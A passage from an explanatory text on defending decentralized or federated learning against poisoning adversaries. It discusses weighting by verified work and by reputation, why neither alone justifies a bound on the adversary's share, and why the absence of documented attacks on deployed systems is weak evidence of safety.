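- With verified work, weight depends on how much correct computation a node has done. The adversary then needs computing power, and someone has to repeat part of the work to check it. This is possible with public text but not with private medical records.
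- With reputation, weight depends on past behaviour. An adversary can earn it by behaving well and then attack, and if new accounts start with some reputation, fake accounts still add weight.

These rules change what an attack costs, but none of them sets α_max by itself. To justify a bound of 0.3, a network's operators would have to show that no owner or likely coalition of owners can obtain that share of the stake or computing power. Counting accounts is not enough, because one owner may have many. Verifying work also doesn't exclude harmful data, because a correct computation on such data passes the check.

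### No documented attack

The studies by Shejwalkar and colleagues and by Portnoy and colleagues, and the research on weight attacks, all rely on simulations or cost estimates. None documents an attack on a deployed system.

A lack of reported attacks would be weak evidence of safety, because a provider may not notice a successful attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that could reach 85% accuracy but reaches only 78% to 82% because of attackers. Without a reliable benchmark, its provider would assume this was the best accuracy possible.
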